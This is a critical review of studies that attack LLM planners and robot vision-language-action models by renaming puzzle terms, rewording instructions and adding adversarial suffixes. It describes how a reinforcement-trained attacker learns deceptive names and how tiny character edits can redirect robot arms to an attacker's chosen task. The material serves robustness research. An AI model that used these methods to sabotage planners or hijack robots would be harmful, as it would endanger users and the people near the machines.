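How much renaming lowers a model's score depends heavily on the new names. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested the open reasoning model QwQ-32B on 300 four-block puzzles under 15 sets of names. It solved 96% of the puzzles with the usual names and between 5% and 47% with the new ones. Scores were lowest when the names told a coherent but false story, such as gardening or a court case, or used pairs of opposites like "open" and "close". Unconnected words lowered the score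 less. Since scores varied this much between sets of names that nobody had optimised, a search for bad names should be able to lower them further.

### Training a small model to choose bad names

Obadinma and Zhu built such a search, which they call Symbolic-Swapper. Their attacker is a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, a small model by current standards. They train it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries things and learns from a score. Each round works like this:

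1. The attacker reads a description of the task and writes four complete lists of deceptive names.
2. A program inserts each list into the same randomly chosen puzzle.
3. A planner tries to solve the four versions. DeepSeek-V3.2 does this job during training because the main target, DeepSeek-R1, would cost too much.
4. A checker tests the plans. A list earns 2 points if the plan fails and 0 if it works.
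5. Training makes the attacker more likely to write lists that scored above the group's average and less likely to write the others.

The last step is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. If list i has reward r_i, and the group has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the list's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ.

Suppose one list makes the planner fail and earns 2.3 points, including a bonus explained below, while the other three earn 0. The mean is 0.575 and the standard deviation about 1.0, so the first list has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. The actual program uses ranks within the group, which serve the same purpose. Comparing lists on the same puzzle helps because some puzzles are harder than others. If the planner solves all four versions, the attacker learns almost nothing from the round. Two other terms in the training keep each update small, so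 one lucky round cannot change the attacker much.

The attacker gets a bonus of up to 0.5 points for names far in meaning from the originals and loses 0.1 points for each duplicate, missing or unchanged name. Before reinforcement learning starts, the attacker also learns from 500 lists of names that had made planners fail at least 60% of the time. During training, another language model reads the planner's failed reasoning and writes short comments on which names caused trouble. The attacker sees one of these comments in some rounds.

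To measure what these additions contribute, Obadinma and Zhu trained several versions of the attacker three times each and tested them on one task, Unlock. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the plan in one go, it solved 27% of the puzzles against an attacker trained with plain GRPO and 14% against one trained with all the additions. The drop was larger when the planner used ReAct, from 85% to 53%.

A symbolic solver confirms that each renamed puzzle is still solvable before any model receives it, and the program replaces duplicate names with numbered ones. The solver checks labels much more reliably than the two language models that Lan and colleagues used. It guarantees that a correct plan exists, but not that the prompt is easy to read. In one example, an action's new name contains a question mark, which the same prompt also uses to mark variables.

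### How much the new names hurt

The experiment covers three tasks. In Go To Object, an agent on a small grid has to walk up to a particular object, such as a red ball, and declare that it is done. In Unlock, it has to fetch a key and open a locked door. The third task is Blocks World with up to five blocks.

Each model plans in four ways. In zero-shot planning, it writes the whole plan at once. In backprompting, it is told when its plan has failed and gets up to three attempts. In ReAct, it again chooses one action at a time, here for up to 20 steps. In LLMFP, it turns the puzzle into a formal optimisation problem and writes code to solve it.

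Obadinma and Zhu compare names generated by the trained attacker with random English words and with names generated by the same small model before training. Each condition has 250 puzzles. Each renamed condition uses five puzzles per list of names, so it covers about 50 lists. Because some lists are much harder than others, the results are less certain than they would be with 250 independent puzzles.

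This table gives DeepSeek-R1's success rates.

| Task | Method | Usual names | Random words | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | zero-shot | 83% | 73% | 63% | 14% |
| Unlock | backprompting | 85% | 75% | 66% | 27% |
| Unlock | ReAct | 99% | 92% | 95% | 53% |
| Unlock | LLMFP | 98% | 93% | 83% | 3% |
| Go To Object | zero-shot | 97% | 94% | 57% | 29% |
| Go To Object | backprompting | 100% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
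| Go To Object | ReAct | 100% | 99% | 97% | 92% |
| Go To Object | LLMFP | 93% | 87% | 83% | 20% |
| Blocks World | zero-shot | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| Blocks World | backprompting | 92% | 80% | 96% | 76% |
| Blocks World | ReAct | 64% | 24% | 36% | 16% |
| Blocks World | LLMFP | 72% | 36% | 32% | 30% |

In Obadinma and Zhu's results, the unweighted average of the twelve rows falls from 89% to 39%, a drop of 50 percentage points, or 56% of the original score. They summarise their results as a loss of over 70%, which is true of the worst cases but not of the typical one. Only five rows lose more than 70% of their original score, and only two lose more than 70 percentage points.

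Even so, the attack clearly works, including on planners it was not trained against. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 88% with the usual names, 74% with the untrained attacker's names, 68% with random words and 43% with the trained attacker's names. Across both models, the trained attacker produced the lowest score in 23 of 24 combinations of task and method. Its names also lowered the zero-shot scores of two other models, Qwen3-Next-80B and gpt-oss-120b, on all three tasks, though sometimes by little more than random words did.

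How much further the trained names lower scores than random words do depends on the task. In Unlock, random words lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by an average of 8 points, and the trained names lowered it by 67. In Blocks World, random words lowered it by 30 points and the trained names by 40, so most of the drop there comes from simply replacing the familiar words.

The trained names in the printed examples are often jumbles of letters or several words run together, while the random baseline uses real English words. There is no control with random jumbles of the same length, which might have caused much of the same drop in performance, so the table cannot separate the effect of the search from the effect of unreadable names. Length alone does not explain the drop, since on Go To Object the trained lists that made DeepSeek-R1 fail had shorter names on average than those it handled.

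### Why some methods held up better

ReAct did best on Go To Object, where DeepSeek-R1 still solved 92% of the puzzles with the trained names. After each action, the model is told where the agent now stands or that the action was impossible, so a planner that has misunderstood a name can find out by trying it. On Blocks World, however, ReAct was already the weakest method with the usual names, and it solved 16% of the puzzles with the trained ones.

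Backprompting also recovered much of the loss, perhaps mainly because it gives the model more attempts. Three independent attempts, each with the zero-shot success rate, would solve about 36% of the puzzles on Unlock, 64% on Go To Object and 70% on Blocks World. Backprompting solved 27%, 74% and 76%, respectively.

Handing a puzzle to a solver should make the names irrelevant. LLMFP's drop from 98% to 3% on Unlock is weak evidence against this, because Obadinma and Zhu had no solver for the two grid tasks. LLMFP could only test whether a plan was correct, and the language model still had to come up with it. In Blocks World, where LLMFP did have a solver, it scored only slightly lower with the trained names (30%) than with random words (36%). The errors there presumably arise before the solver runs, when the model has to write the puzzle down correctly.

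The measurement may add some failures. In zero-shot planning, another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, extracts the list of actions from the answer for the checker. If GPT-4.1-mini garbles an odd name, a correct plan counts as a failure.

### Asking the model to translate the names back

Obadinma and Zhu tested whether the planners fail because they cannot work out what the new names mean. They gave DeepSeek-R1 a renamed task and asked it to replace each name with a sensible one based on the context. They then rewrote the task with the replacements and asked for a plan. GPT-4.1-mini judged how many of the replacements matched the function of the original names.

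On Go To Object, DeepSeek-R1 recovered most of the names and then planned well, even for the lists it had failed on before. The table shows the results that Obadinma and Zhu report as numbers.

| Task | Model | Success with trained names | Success after translation | Success with usual names | Names judged recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go To Object | o4-mini | 60% | 98% | 100% | 82% |
| Blocks World | o4-mini | 40% | 64% | 92% | 49% |
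| Blocks World | DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 55% | 89% | 53% |

They conclude that the models can work out what the words stand for but don't use that knowledge when planning. The Go To Object results support this conclusion, but the Blocks World results support it much less, because translation reversed less than half of the drop in success.

The recovery figures for Blocks World are also generous, because five of its 14 names are labels for blocks, and the judge's instructions accept any common object or generic label as a match. If all five were counted as matches, only about two of the nine action and predicate names were recovered. Planning still improved by more than 20 points, so part of the benefit may come from having readable words in the prompt, whether or not they are the right ones.

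Unlike the planning prompt, the translation request also tells the model that someone has corrupted the names, which could affect the results. A simple control would add that sentence to the planning prompt and ask for a plan directly. If success rose, the models' failures would come more from relying on the usual meanings of the names than from any difficulty in combining translation with planning.

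The models' written reasoning suggests that they sometimes give up. Words such as "wait" and "however" often signal that a model is correcting itself. In the Go To Object puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 used such words 61 times on average with the usual names, but only about 4 times with the trained lists that made it fail. In one Blocks World example, it noticed that the first action in its plan was impossible, wrote "Perhaps the objects are not what I think", and submitted the plan anyway.

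Kharlapenko and colleagues offer a possible explanation, based on the internal values that QwQ-32B computed for each renamed action as it reasoned. At first these values depended on the action's name. Over roughly 7,000 tokens, the values for the same action under different names became more alike, as if the model were building a version of the action that did not depend on its name. When the researchers inserted these later values early in new attempts, accuracy rose from about a third to as much as 43%. The model therefore seems to translate the names gradually while it plans, so stopping early or getting confused would leave the translation incomplete. The study used a different model and different names, so it does not show that DeepSeek-R1 fails for the same reason.

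### Rewriting the puzzle before planning

These results suggest replacing the puzzle's names with clear ones before planning. One call to the model proposes the new names, and a program substitutes them throughout the prompt. The model then plans, and the program converts the plan back to the original names. The program should reject any translation that gives two symbols the same name, since that could change the puzzle.

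Replacing the names seems to matter. In the 2024 tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the puzzles when the prompt included a translation of the Mystery names but the model still had to plan in the new vocabulary. GPT-4 is a much older model, though, and solved only about a third of the puzzles even with the usual names.

The remedy is risky because a translator that misreads the puzzle could give it names that form a coherent but false story, the kind of naming that hurt QwQ-32B most. Obadinma and Zhu do not report a translation test for Unlock, where the trained names hurt performance most.

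Some researchers try to build planners that renaming does not affect. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, a planner trained only on ordinary names solved none of the renamed puzzles and tended to use the original actions instead. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes training that addresses this weakness by steadily raising the chance of arbitrary names from 0 to 100%. *GADAR* (2026) goes further and turns each puzzle into a graph that contains no names. An automatic test confirms that the graph stays identical after a renaming, so renaming cannot affect this planner.

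### What newer models do with strange names

The trained attack is a severe test because it replaces every occurrence of 21 names in Unlock, 23 in Go To Object and 14 in Blocks World. An Unlock prompt lists more than 200 facts about which squares are adjacent, so renaming that one relation changes all of them. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of typos or synonyms.

An attacker would have to rename actions consistently in the files or software interfaces that a planner reads, and someone with that much access could often do harm in simpler ways. The problem probably arises more often by accident. For example, business software may identify its functions by automatically generated codes, which a planner then has to work with.

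Newer models handle arbitrary names much better. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new puzzles of eight types, some with plans of over 1,000 steps, and replaced all the names with random strings. A program checked every plan.

| Planner | Solved with usual names | Solved with random strings | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
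| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional program) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

A model may recognise a famous puzzle despite the new names. QwQ-32B recognised Blocks World when the names were random strings, and its reasoning became far shorter. Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognised four of the eight puzzle types. But recognition does not seem to explain its strong score, because with the new names it solved seven fewer puzzles in total on the types it recognised and seven fewer on those it never recognised. Some of these small differences are probably chance, since on one type it solved four more puzzles with the random strings than without them.

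*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much wider gap between two recent models on Mystery Blocksworld, with Gemini 3 Flash solving 97% of the puzzles and GPT-5.4 only 33%. The renaming is unlikely to be the only reason for GPT-5.4's low score, because the model also solved only 21% and 49% of two puzzle sets with ordinary names. A language model scored the answers, and the researchers warn that such judges are unreliable. GPT-5.4 reached 100% when it wrote the puzzle in a formal planning language, revised that version using error messages and passed it to a conventional planning program.

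None of these newer tests used names optimised against a planner, and Obadinma and Zhu tested no current frontier model. A model that handles random names well could still fail badly on optimised ones. In Unlock, random words lowered DeepSeek-R1's zero-shot planning score by only 10 points, but optimised names lowered it by 69.

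## Reworded instructions for a robot arm

Renaming the terms in a planning puzzle provably leaves its solution unchanged, but no such proof exists for rewording an instruction to a robot arm. The results of Wu and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) therefore depend on whether their rewordings kept the original meaning. They tested two systems, VIMA and Instruct2Act, and concluded that slight rewording harms robots in a way that it does not harm text-only models, but their data support a much narrower claim.

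### Two ways to turn an instruction into a movement

*VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduces a model of the same name and the benchmark it learned from, which has 17 kinds of task for a simulated arm at a table. A language model, T5, reads the instruction, which can mix words with pictures of objects. A second network then chooses where the arm should pick something up and put it down. VIMA learned by imitating successful demonstrations, whose instructions follow fixed templates. At the benchmark's easiest level, VIMA has seen every instruction word for word in training, and only the positions of the objects are new.

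Instruct2Act has no training on the benchmark. As Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Instruct2Act*, explain, a general-purpose language model writes a short Python program for each instruction. The program calls one vision model to cut the camera image into objects and another, CLIP, to find the object that fits a phrase such as "the yellow and purple polka dot pan". CLIP turns the phrase into a vector F_T and each cut-out i into a vector F_i, and the program chooses

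i* = argmax_i sim(F_T, F_i),

the object whose vector is most similar to that of the phrase. If CLIP picks the wrong object, the task fails even when the rest of the program is correct. Huang and colleagues used an older OpenAI model to write the programs, and Wu and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo.

Wu and colleagues chose four tasks from the benchmark. In simple manipulation, the arm puts one object into another. In scene understanding, it puts objects with a certain texture, which the instruction shows in a picture of a scene, into a container of a certain colour. In sweeping, it pushes a given number of objects into an area without crossing a line. In "pick in order then restore", it moves an object through one or more containers and returns it to where it started.

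### What the rewordings looked like

The study uses four text edits: synonyms for objects, synonyms for attributes such as colour and pattern, a paraphrase that reorders the sentence, and an elaborated version with unnecessary description. *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics* (Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, includes the requests given to the language model that did the rewording and an example of each edit to the instruction "Put the red swirl block into the purple container."

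The examples make large changes to the instructions. With object synonyms, the block became a "whirligig structure" and the container a "lavishly shaded violet receptacle". The request for attribute synonyms called for much more redundant information and forbade the original words. Its example has 48 words, compared with nine in the original, and adds a swirling design to the container. Elaborated instructions had to be longer than 50 words. Wu and colleagues motivate the study with users who phrase things in their own way, but few users would talk to a robot like this.

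### Success rates before and after

This table gives task success at the easiest level, in percent.

| Task | System | Clean | Object synonyms | Attribute synonyms | Reordered | Elaborated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple manipulation | VIMA | 98.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 66.0 |
| Simple manipulation | Instruct2Act | 47.4 | 26.2 | 43.3 | 23.9 | 21.1 |
| Scene understanding | VIMA | 100.0 | 90.7 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
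| Scene understanding | Instruct2Act | 39.6 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 20.6 | 12.0 |
| Sweeping | VIMA | 94.7 | 90.0 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| Sweeping | Instruct2Act | 20.7 | 10.3 | 0.0 | 20.7 | 6.9 |
| Pick in order then restore | VIMA | 48.0 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| Pick in order then restore | Instruct2Act | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Rewording lowered VIMA's score by about 30 points on simple manipulation and 37 on the restoring task, but by only five or six on the other two. VIMA ran on 150 tasks per cell, so the two large drops are far beyond what chance would explain.

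Wu and colleagues summarise their results as drops of 22.2% for VIMA and 14.6% for Instruct2Act. These are percentage points, from average scores of about 85% and 28% on unedited inputs. The figures cover all seven edits in the study, three of which change images. The four text edits alone lowered VIMA's score by 19.3 points and Instruct2Act's by 15.0.

Instruct2Act lost fewer points on average, but it started much lower and lost a larger share of its clean score. Its 14.6-point drop was a 52% loss, while the other system's 22.2-point drop was a 26% loss. On the restoring task, Instruct2Act fell from 3.4 points to zero.

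### Instruct2Act's strange clean scores

Huang and colleagues reported that Instruct2Act, given purely verbal instructions, scored 86.7% on simple manipulation and 63.0% on the restoring task, far above the 47.4% and 3.4% here. A newer language model should not have made the system so much worse, so the drop probably comes from something else in the set-up.

The sample also seems to be smaller than stated. Wu and colleagues report measuring success over 150 tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 150 gives 3.4%, 6.9% or 10.3%, whereas one, two and three successes out of 29 do. If the sample was 29, the drop on the restoring task comes from a single run, and the drop in sweeping from 20.7% to 6.9% is from six successes to two. A gap as large as the one in sweeping would occur by chance about one time in four.

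Harder versions of the restoring task are more informative, because Instruct2Act, oddly, did much better on them.

| Objects in the restoring task | Clean | Object synonyms | Attribute synonyms | Reordered | Elaborated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to VIMA | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| New combinations of shape and texture | 31.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 24.1 | 13.8 |
| New shapes and textures | 54.2 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 38.0 | 34.5 |

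Wu and colleagues attribute the rise in the clean score to GPT-4-Turbo's reasoning, which they expect to matter more as tasks get more complex. That might explain why a system holds up on hard versions, but not why the same system fails nearly every easy one. Huang and colleagues found that Instruct2Act's scores barely changed between levels, as one would expect of a system that never trained on any of them. Whatever caused the rise, the last row is the study's best evidence on how rewording affects Instruct2Act, and it shows a large effect.

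### Words and images, or words and actions?

Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to misalignment between parts that different teams trained separately. In their account, a robot works only if the model has similar internal representations of the phrase "red swirl block", a longer phrase with the same meaning and the camera's view of the block. If the representation of the longer phrase is too different, the robot looks for an object that isn't there. They call this text-image misalignment and use the synonym edits to cause it.

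Text-action misalignment is a failure to connect the verb or structure of an instruction with the right movement. A system that has only been given instructions of the form "put A into B" may not connect "place A inside B" with the same movement. The reordered and elaborated instructions are meant to cause this failure. Instruct2Act can also fail because the language model may write faulty code, for example by misusing a function.

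The account is plausible, but the VIMA experiment cannot separate the two causes. The printed example of a reordered instruction also changes "red" to "crimson" and "container" to "receptacle", the same synonyms used in the other edits. The average losses are similar, at 20.8 points for the two synonym edits and 17.8 for the other two. The researchers did not measure misalignment directly. They compared the model's action vectors before and after each edit, which shows that the output changed but not where the change began.

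The evidence is better for Instruct2Act. With new shapes and textures, synonyms lowered its score on the restoring task by 46 to 50 points, while reordering and elaboration lowered it by 16 to 20. This is consistent with its design, which passes object descriptions straight to CLIP but uses a strong language model to interpret the sentence. Huang and colleagues, who built Instruct2Act, found a similar weakness. It solved 85.2% of restoring tasks when the instruction showed pictures of the objects and 63.0% when it described them in words, and using a smaller CLIP model lowered its success across tasks. They also say that it handles synonyms "effortlessly", but their example is replacing "rotate" with "spin", a verb that CLIP never has to match, and they give no success rate.

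### One judge, two verdicts

GPT-4-Turbo judged whether each edited instruction still meant the same as the original. In the 2025 version, almost all the rewordings pass. For object synonyms in simple manipulation, the score is 0.993 (149 of 150 instructions), compared with 0.093 (14 of 150) in the 2024 version. For reordered instructions in the restoring task, the score rose from 0.060 in the 2024 version to 1.000 in the 2025 version.

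The instructions seem to be the same in both versions, because VIMA's success rates under all four edits on all four tasks are identical to the decimal. Only the judge's verdict changed, presumably because the researchers asked the judge the question differently. A label check whose result can change from 9% to 99% is very weak evidence about the labels.

Probably only some of the reworded instructions were misleading. VIMA still completed two thirds of the simple tasks with object synonyms, so most of those instructions must have let the robot work out the right object. But it is false to describe a container as having a swirl when it has none, and if another container on the table does have a swirl, the robot has reason to choose that one. A person would need to check each instruction against its scene, and then VIMA's success rate could be recalculated on the instructions that describe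 the right object accurately.

The 2024 version also includes a combined attack, which picks the edit that does the most damage while keeping the judge's score high. The attack cut VIMA's success rate to 50.0% on simple manipulation and 0.7% on the restoring task. These figures are the worst of several tries, so they are a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary rewording.

### A second laboratory's paraphrases

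In *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*, Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) trained their own model with VIMA's design on the original templates, then tested it on paraphrases. They wrote the paraphrase templates by hand and took care not to introduce ambiguity. Of the edits Wu and colleagues studied, reordering is the closest to these paraphrases.

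| Task | Wu and colleagues, clean | Reordered | Parekh and colleagues, clean | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple manipulation | 98.7 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Scene understanding | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Sweeping | 94.7 | 88.7 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| Pick in order then restore | 48.0 | 16.0 | 73.5 | 64.0 |

The losses almost vanish in the study by Parekh and colleagues. Two differences in method probably explain much of this. Parekh and colleagues kept the pictures of objects in the instructions, so their paraphrases changed only the words around the pictures. They also allowed up to ten actions per task, more than the benchmark's default, which gave the arm more chances to correct a mistake. The two studies suggest that VIMA copes with a new verb or word order but has trouble with unfamiliar descriptions of objects, which favours the text-image explanation.

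Paraphrasing can hurt or help a lot on individual tasks, though. When instructions were paraphrased, the score of Parekh and colleagues' model fell from 91.5% to 60.5% at stacking objects in a given order, but rose from 8.5% to 57.0% at rearranging objects and then putting them back. A model whose scores change this much is sensitive to wording, even if its average over all tasks hardly changes.

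Other tests by Parekh and colleagues cast doubt on Wu and colleagues' claim that VIMA's losses on scene understanding and sweeping were small because it is good at understanding context. When Parekh and colleagues blanked out the entire instruction, a model of the same design, trained on paraphrases, still solved 52.4% of tasks at the easiest level, compared with 82.7% with the instruction. It could still do the sweeping task, because that is the only training task in which the arm holds a spatula. The edits to the sweeping instruction may have had little effect on VIMA because it could infer most of the task from the tool.

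The clean scores are also uncertain. When Parekh and colleagues ran the VIMA model that Jiang and colleagues had released, they got 3.0% on the restoring task, while the original paper reports 43.0%. They spent several weeks on the discrepancy without resolving it.

### Text edits against image changes

Wu and colleagues also altered what the robot saw, and they conclude that the systems withstand rewording better than changes to the image. VIMA lost an average of 29.9 points from image changes, compared with 18.7 from the text-image edits and 17.8 from the text-action edits. (The text-image group includes one image change, the insertion of an object that isn't there.)

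The 29.9-point drop is an average. Blurring, noise and colour filters lowered VIMA's score by only about 6 points, while geometric changes lowered it by 54. The 2024 version reports these separately for simple manipulation, where the score without any changes is 98.7%.

| Image change | VIMA's success |
|---|---|
| Blurring | 98.7% |
| Noise | 98.0% |
| Shifting the image by 5% of its size | 90.0% |
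| Cropping 2% from the edges | 16.7% |
| Rotating by up to 2 degrees | 13.3% |

So rewording the instructions does much more harm than a noisy camera and much less than a slightly tilted one. Whether image changes do more harm on average than text edits depends on which changes are averaged.

The collapse under rotation is suspicious because a turn of 2 degrees moves even the corners of a square image by only about 2.5% of its width, less than the 5% shift that VIMA mostly tolerated. The cause may be the map that marks which pixels belong to which object. If the researchers rotated and cropped this map along with the photograph, the software may have blended neighbouring labels and created objects that don't exist. VIMA is sensitive to such errors. A false object in the map cut its success to 68.0%, while a white rectangle in the photograph left it at 96.7%. If the software did create false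 objects, it would account for part of the collapse.

When a geometric change shifts the camera image, the real objects stay where they were, so a robot that relies on the image reaches for the wrong place. This error comes from acting correctly on false information, which is a different fault from misreading a true instruction.

### How errors add up over a task

Wu and colleagues give a bound on errors over a task of T steps that grows in proportion to δT². The bound is on the expected number of wrong steps, although they call it a probability, and the two quantities grow at different rates.

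If the first error has probability δ at each step and every later step is then wrong too, step t is right only if none of the first t steps has failed, which has probability (1 − δ)^t. The expected number of wrong steps is the sum of the chances that each step is wrong:

E = Σ_{t=1}^{T} [1 − (1 − δ)^t] ≤ Σ_{t=1}^{T} δt = δT(T + 1)/2.

This is the O(δT²) in the study. The probability that anything goes wrong at all is

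P = 1 − (1 − δ)^T ≤ δT,

which grows at most in proportion to T and never exceeds 1. With δ at 5%, ten steps give P = 40% and E = 2.4 wrong steps. Twenty steps give P = 64% and E = 7.8. Doubling the length of the task more than triples the number of wrong steps but raises the chance of an error by a factor of only 1.6.

The benchmark scores a task as solved or not solved. If one error is enough to fail, success depends on P, and the quadratic growth does not affect the results.

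VIMA's results fit fairly well with a loss that compounds over each action. According to Parekh and colleagues, the benchmark's demonstrations take one or two actions for simple manipulation and three or four for the restoring task. Object synonyms cut VIMA's success on simple manipulation from 98.7% to 66.7%, which is 68% of its clean rate. If every action in the restoring task suffers the same proportional loss, success there should fall from 48.0% to between 48.0 × 0.68⁴ ≈ 10% and 48.0 × 0.68³ ≈ 15%, and the measured figure is 8.7%. For the same task, this calculation predicts 18–23% under reordering, where VIMA scored 16.0%, and 10–14% under elaboration, where it scored 8.7%.

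This is only a rough check, since the errors are not independent. Longer tasks also don't always suffer large losses. Sweeping takes up to eight actions in the demonstrations, but VIMA lost only about six points on it, probably because the order of the sweeps matters little and the spatula shows which task it is.

### Are robots fragile in a way that text models are not?

Wu and colleagues write that connecting language models to robots creates a fragility "absent in purely text-based tasks". Their only support for this is the example that GPT-4 names the capital of France however the question is phrased.

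That example differs from the robot tests in the model, the task and the kind of rewording. GPT-4 is a far larger model than VIMA, which learned its task from a narrow set of templates. The question about France has a famous answer, and adding "could you tell me" to it is a much smaller change than calling a block a "whirligig structure". Wu and colleagues did not try the same rewording requests on an ordinary language task, so they have no text-only baseline for comparison. Lan and colleagues measured both language tasks and physical decisions. Edits changed both, but differences in method left it unclear which were more sensitive to the edits.

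The argument that errors accumulate doesn't fill the gap. Its derivation doesn't involve cameras or motors, so it applies equally to a text-only model that solves a long problem step by step.

Instruct2Act would allow a cleaner test because its planner is a general-purpose language model. Researchers could give GPT-4-Turbo the same reworded instructions with a written list of the objects on the table. If it chose the right object and destination from the list but the full system failed from the camera image, the problem would be in matching words to pictures, as Wu and colleagues suspect. In their own experiment, VIMA recovered most of its success when a language model restored the original wording, which is some evidence that GPT models can understand the rewordings.

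## Short text edits to models that control robots directly

Researchers can test Instruct2Act's planner separately from its vision models. A VLA uses a single network for both planning and vision, so researchers have to run the whole robot to find out what a text edit does.

Most of the tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a wine bottle on a cabinet. Its four suites have ten tasks each. Spatial tasks depend on where an object is, Object tasks on which object to pick up, and Goal tasks on what to do with the things in the scene. Long tasks have several stages.

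### One instruction, many decisions

A VLA reads its instruction again at every decision. At decision k, the model Π receives the instruction x and the current images g(s_k), and its movements change the situation from s_k to s_{k+1}. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this loop as

s_{k+1} = F(s_k, Π(x, g(s_k))),

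where F stands for the physics of the scene. In their tests, the model π0.5 predicts ten steps of movement, carries out five and then looks again. A Goal task takes it about 105 steps, so it reads the same instruction about 21 times. OpenVLA, an older open model, predicts one step at a time and would read it about 100 times.

A misspelt word in x therefore influences every decision in the run, and each decision changes what the robot sees next. If the first reach ends a few centimetres off, the gripper may nudge the object or hide it from the camera. The next decision is then based on an image that the clean run would not have produced.

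Puthumanaillam and colleagues derive a bound on how far such a run can drift. Let d_k be the distance between the situation in the edited run and the situation in a reference run, and let ε_k be the difference between the actions that the two would take in the edited run's current situation. Then

d_K ≤ L Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} α^{K−1−k} ε_k,

where L measures how strongly actions affect the situation, and α how much an existing gap can grow from one decision to the next. They use a run that reaches the attacker's goal as the reference, but the same algebra applies to the clean run. Suppose there are 21 decisions. If α is 1.1, the first deviation can count nearly seven times as much as the last. If α is 0.9, the robot tends to correct itself, and the first deviation shrinks to about an eighth of its size.

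### Making a movement persist and changing the task

Jones, Robey and colleagues attacked OpenVLA in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (2025) with GCG, the gradient-guided suffix search that other researchers used on household planners. According to Puthumanaillam and colleagues, a suffix could make OpenVLA output a chosen low-level movement for many steps while the images changed.

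Making a robot complete a different task is harder, because it has to reach, grasp, lift, carry and release at the right moments. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested whether an instruction that still reads like the original could do this. They searched for one by running candidate edits on the robot and scoring each on the situations it led to. They rejected any edit that named the attacker's goal or told the robot to ignore its instruction.

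An attack counts as successful if the robot ends in the state the attacker chose and fails the original task. The success rate includes only cases in which the model could do both tasks when asked plainly. Across nine models, it ranged from 82.8% to 97.5%, with edits averaging two to six characters. The attack also worked on a real robot arm, using edits found on that arm.

The search tested candidate edits in the same episode it was later scored on, with the objects in the same places. The high rates therefore show that a tiny harmful edit exists for nearly every episode. This is a worst case, and it is weak evidence of how ordinary typos affect the models. When Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) shuffled the words of LIBERO instructions in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, π0.5 still completed 95.2% of tasks, the same as with the original instructions.

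In π0.5, the successful edits worked mainly through the word for the destination. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues replaced the model's internal values for the misspelt destination with those from the clean instruction, the robot's first movements no longer resembled the attacker's task. Doing the same for a word like "put" had little effect.

### VLA-Fool and its missing baseline

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) built VLA-Fool, a set of attacks on text, images and both together. They tested it on one model, a version of OpenVLA trained further on LIBERO, and reported failure rates, the share of runs in which the robot does not complete the task.

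The table shows two of Yan and colleagues' text attacks, GCG and a random-code suffix, which is code-like text not optimised by a search. They do not report how often the model fails without an attack, so the first row uses the clean success rates that Puthumanaillam and colleagues list for OpenVLA.

| Failure rate | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean instruction | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
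| GCG | 73.8% | 80.0% | 88.1% | 75.0% | 79.2% |
| Random-code suffix | 69.1% | 76.7% | 100% | 83.3% | 82.3% |

Yan and colleagues report a random-code failure rate of 83.33% in their text, but that is the figure for the Long suite, and the average is 82.26%. If the clean rates apply, GCG raised the failure rate by about 56 percentage points and random code raised it by about 59.

The clean rates may not apply exactly. Zhan and colleagues list the same four figures for OpenVLA, to the decimal, so both teams probably copied them from an earlier publication. Yan and colleagues also stopped every run after 200 steps, which may be too few for some Long tasks.

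It is also unclear which runs the failure rates cover. Yan and colleagues say they ran five trials per task, which would be 50 runs per suite, but their percentages fit samples of 42, 30, 42 and 24 runs. For example, 73.81% is 31 out of 42. If they left out the runs that the model failed without an attack, the failure rate without an attack should not be subtracted from these figures.

Either way, the random code did as much damage as the optimised edits. This is the control that the household suffix study lacked, and it suggests that searching for harmful tokens added nothing here. OpenVLA seems to fail on almost any strange text. Zhan and colleagues found a similar effect in π0, the predecessor of π0.5, which did worse with garbled instructions than with none. It completed 25.2% of tasks when the instruction was blank, but only 7.8% when a placeholder replaced about four words in five.

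Yan and colleagues also restricted GCG to four kinds of wording change. Replacing names with vague words like "the object" led to failure in 74% of runs, and changing the words for colour, size or material led to failure in 56%. Adding negations or comparisons caused failure in about half of the runs, and making words for position and quantity less precise caused failure in about 40%.

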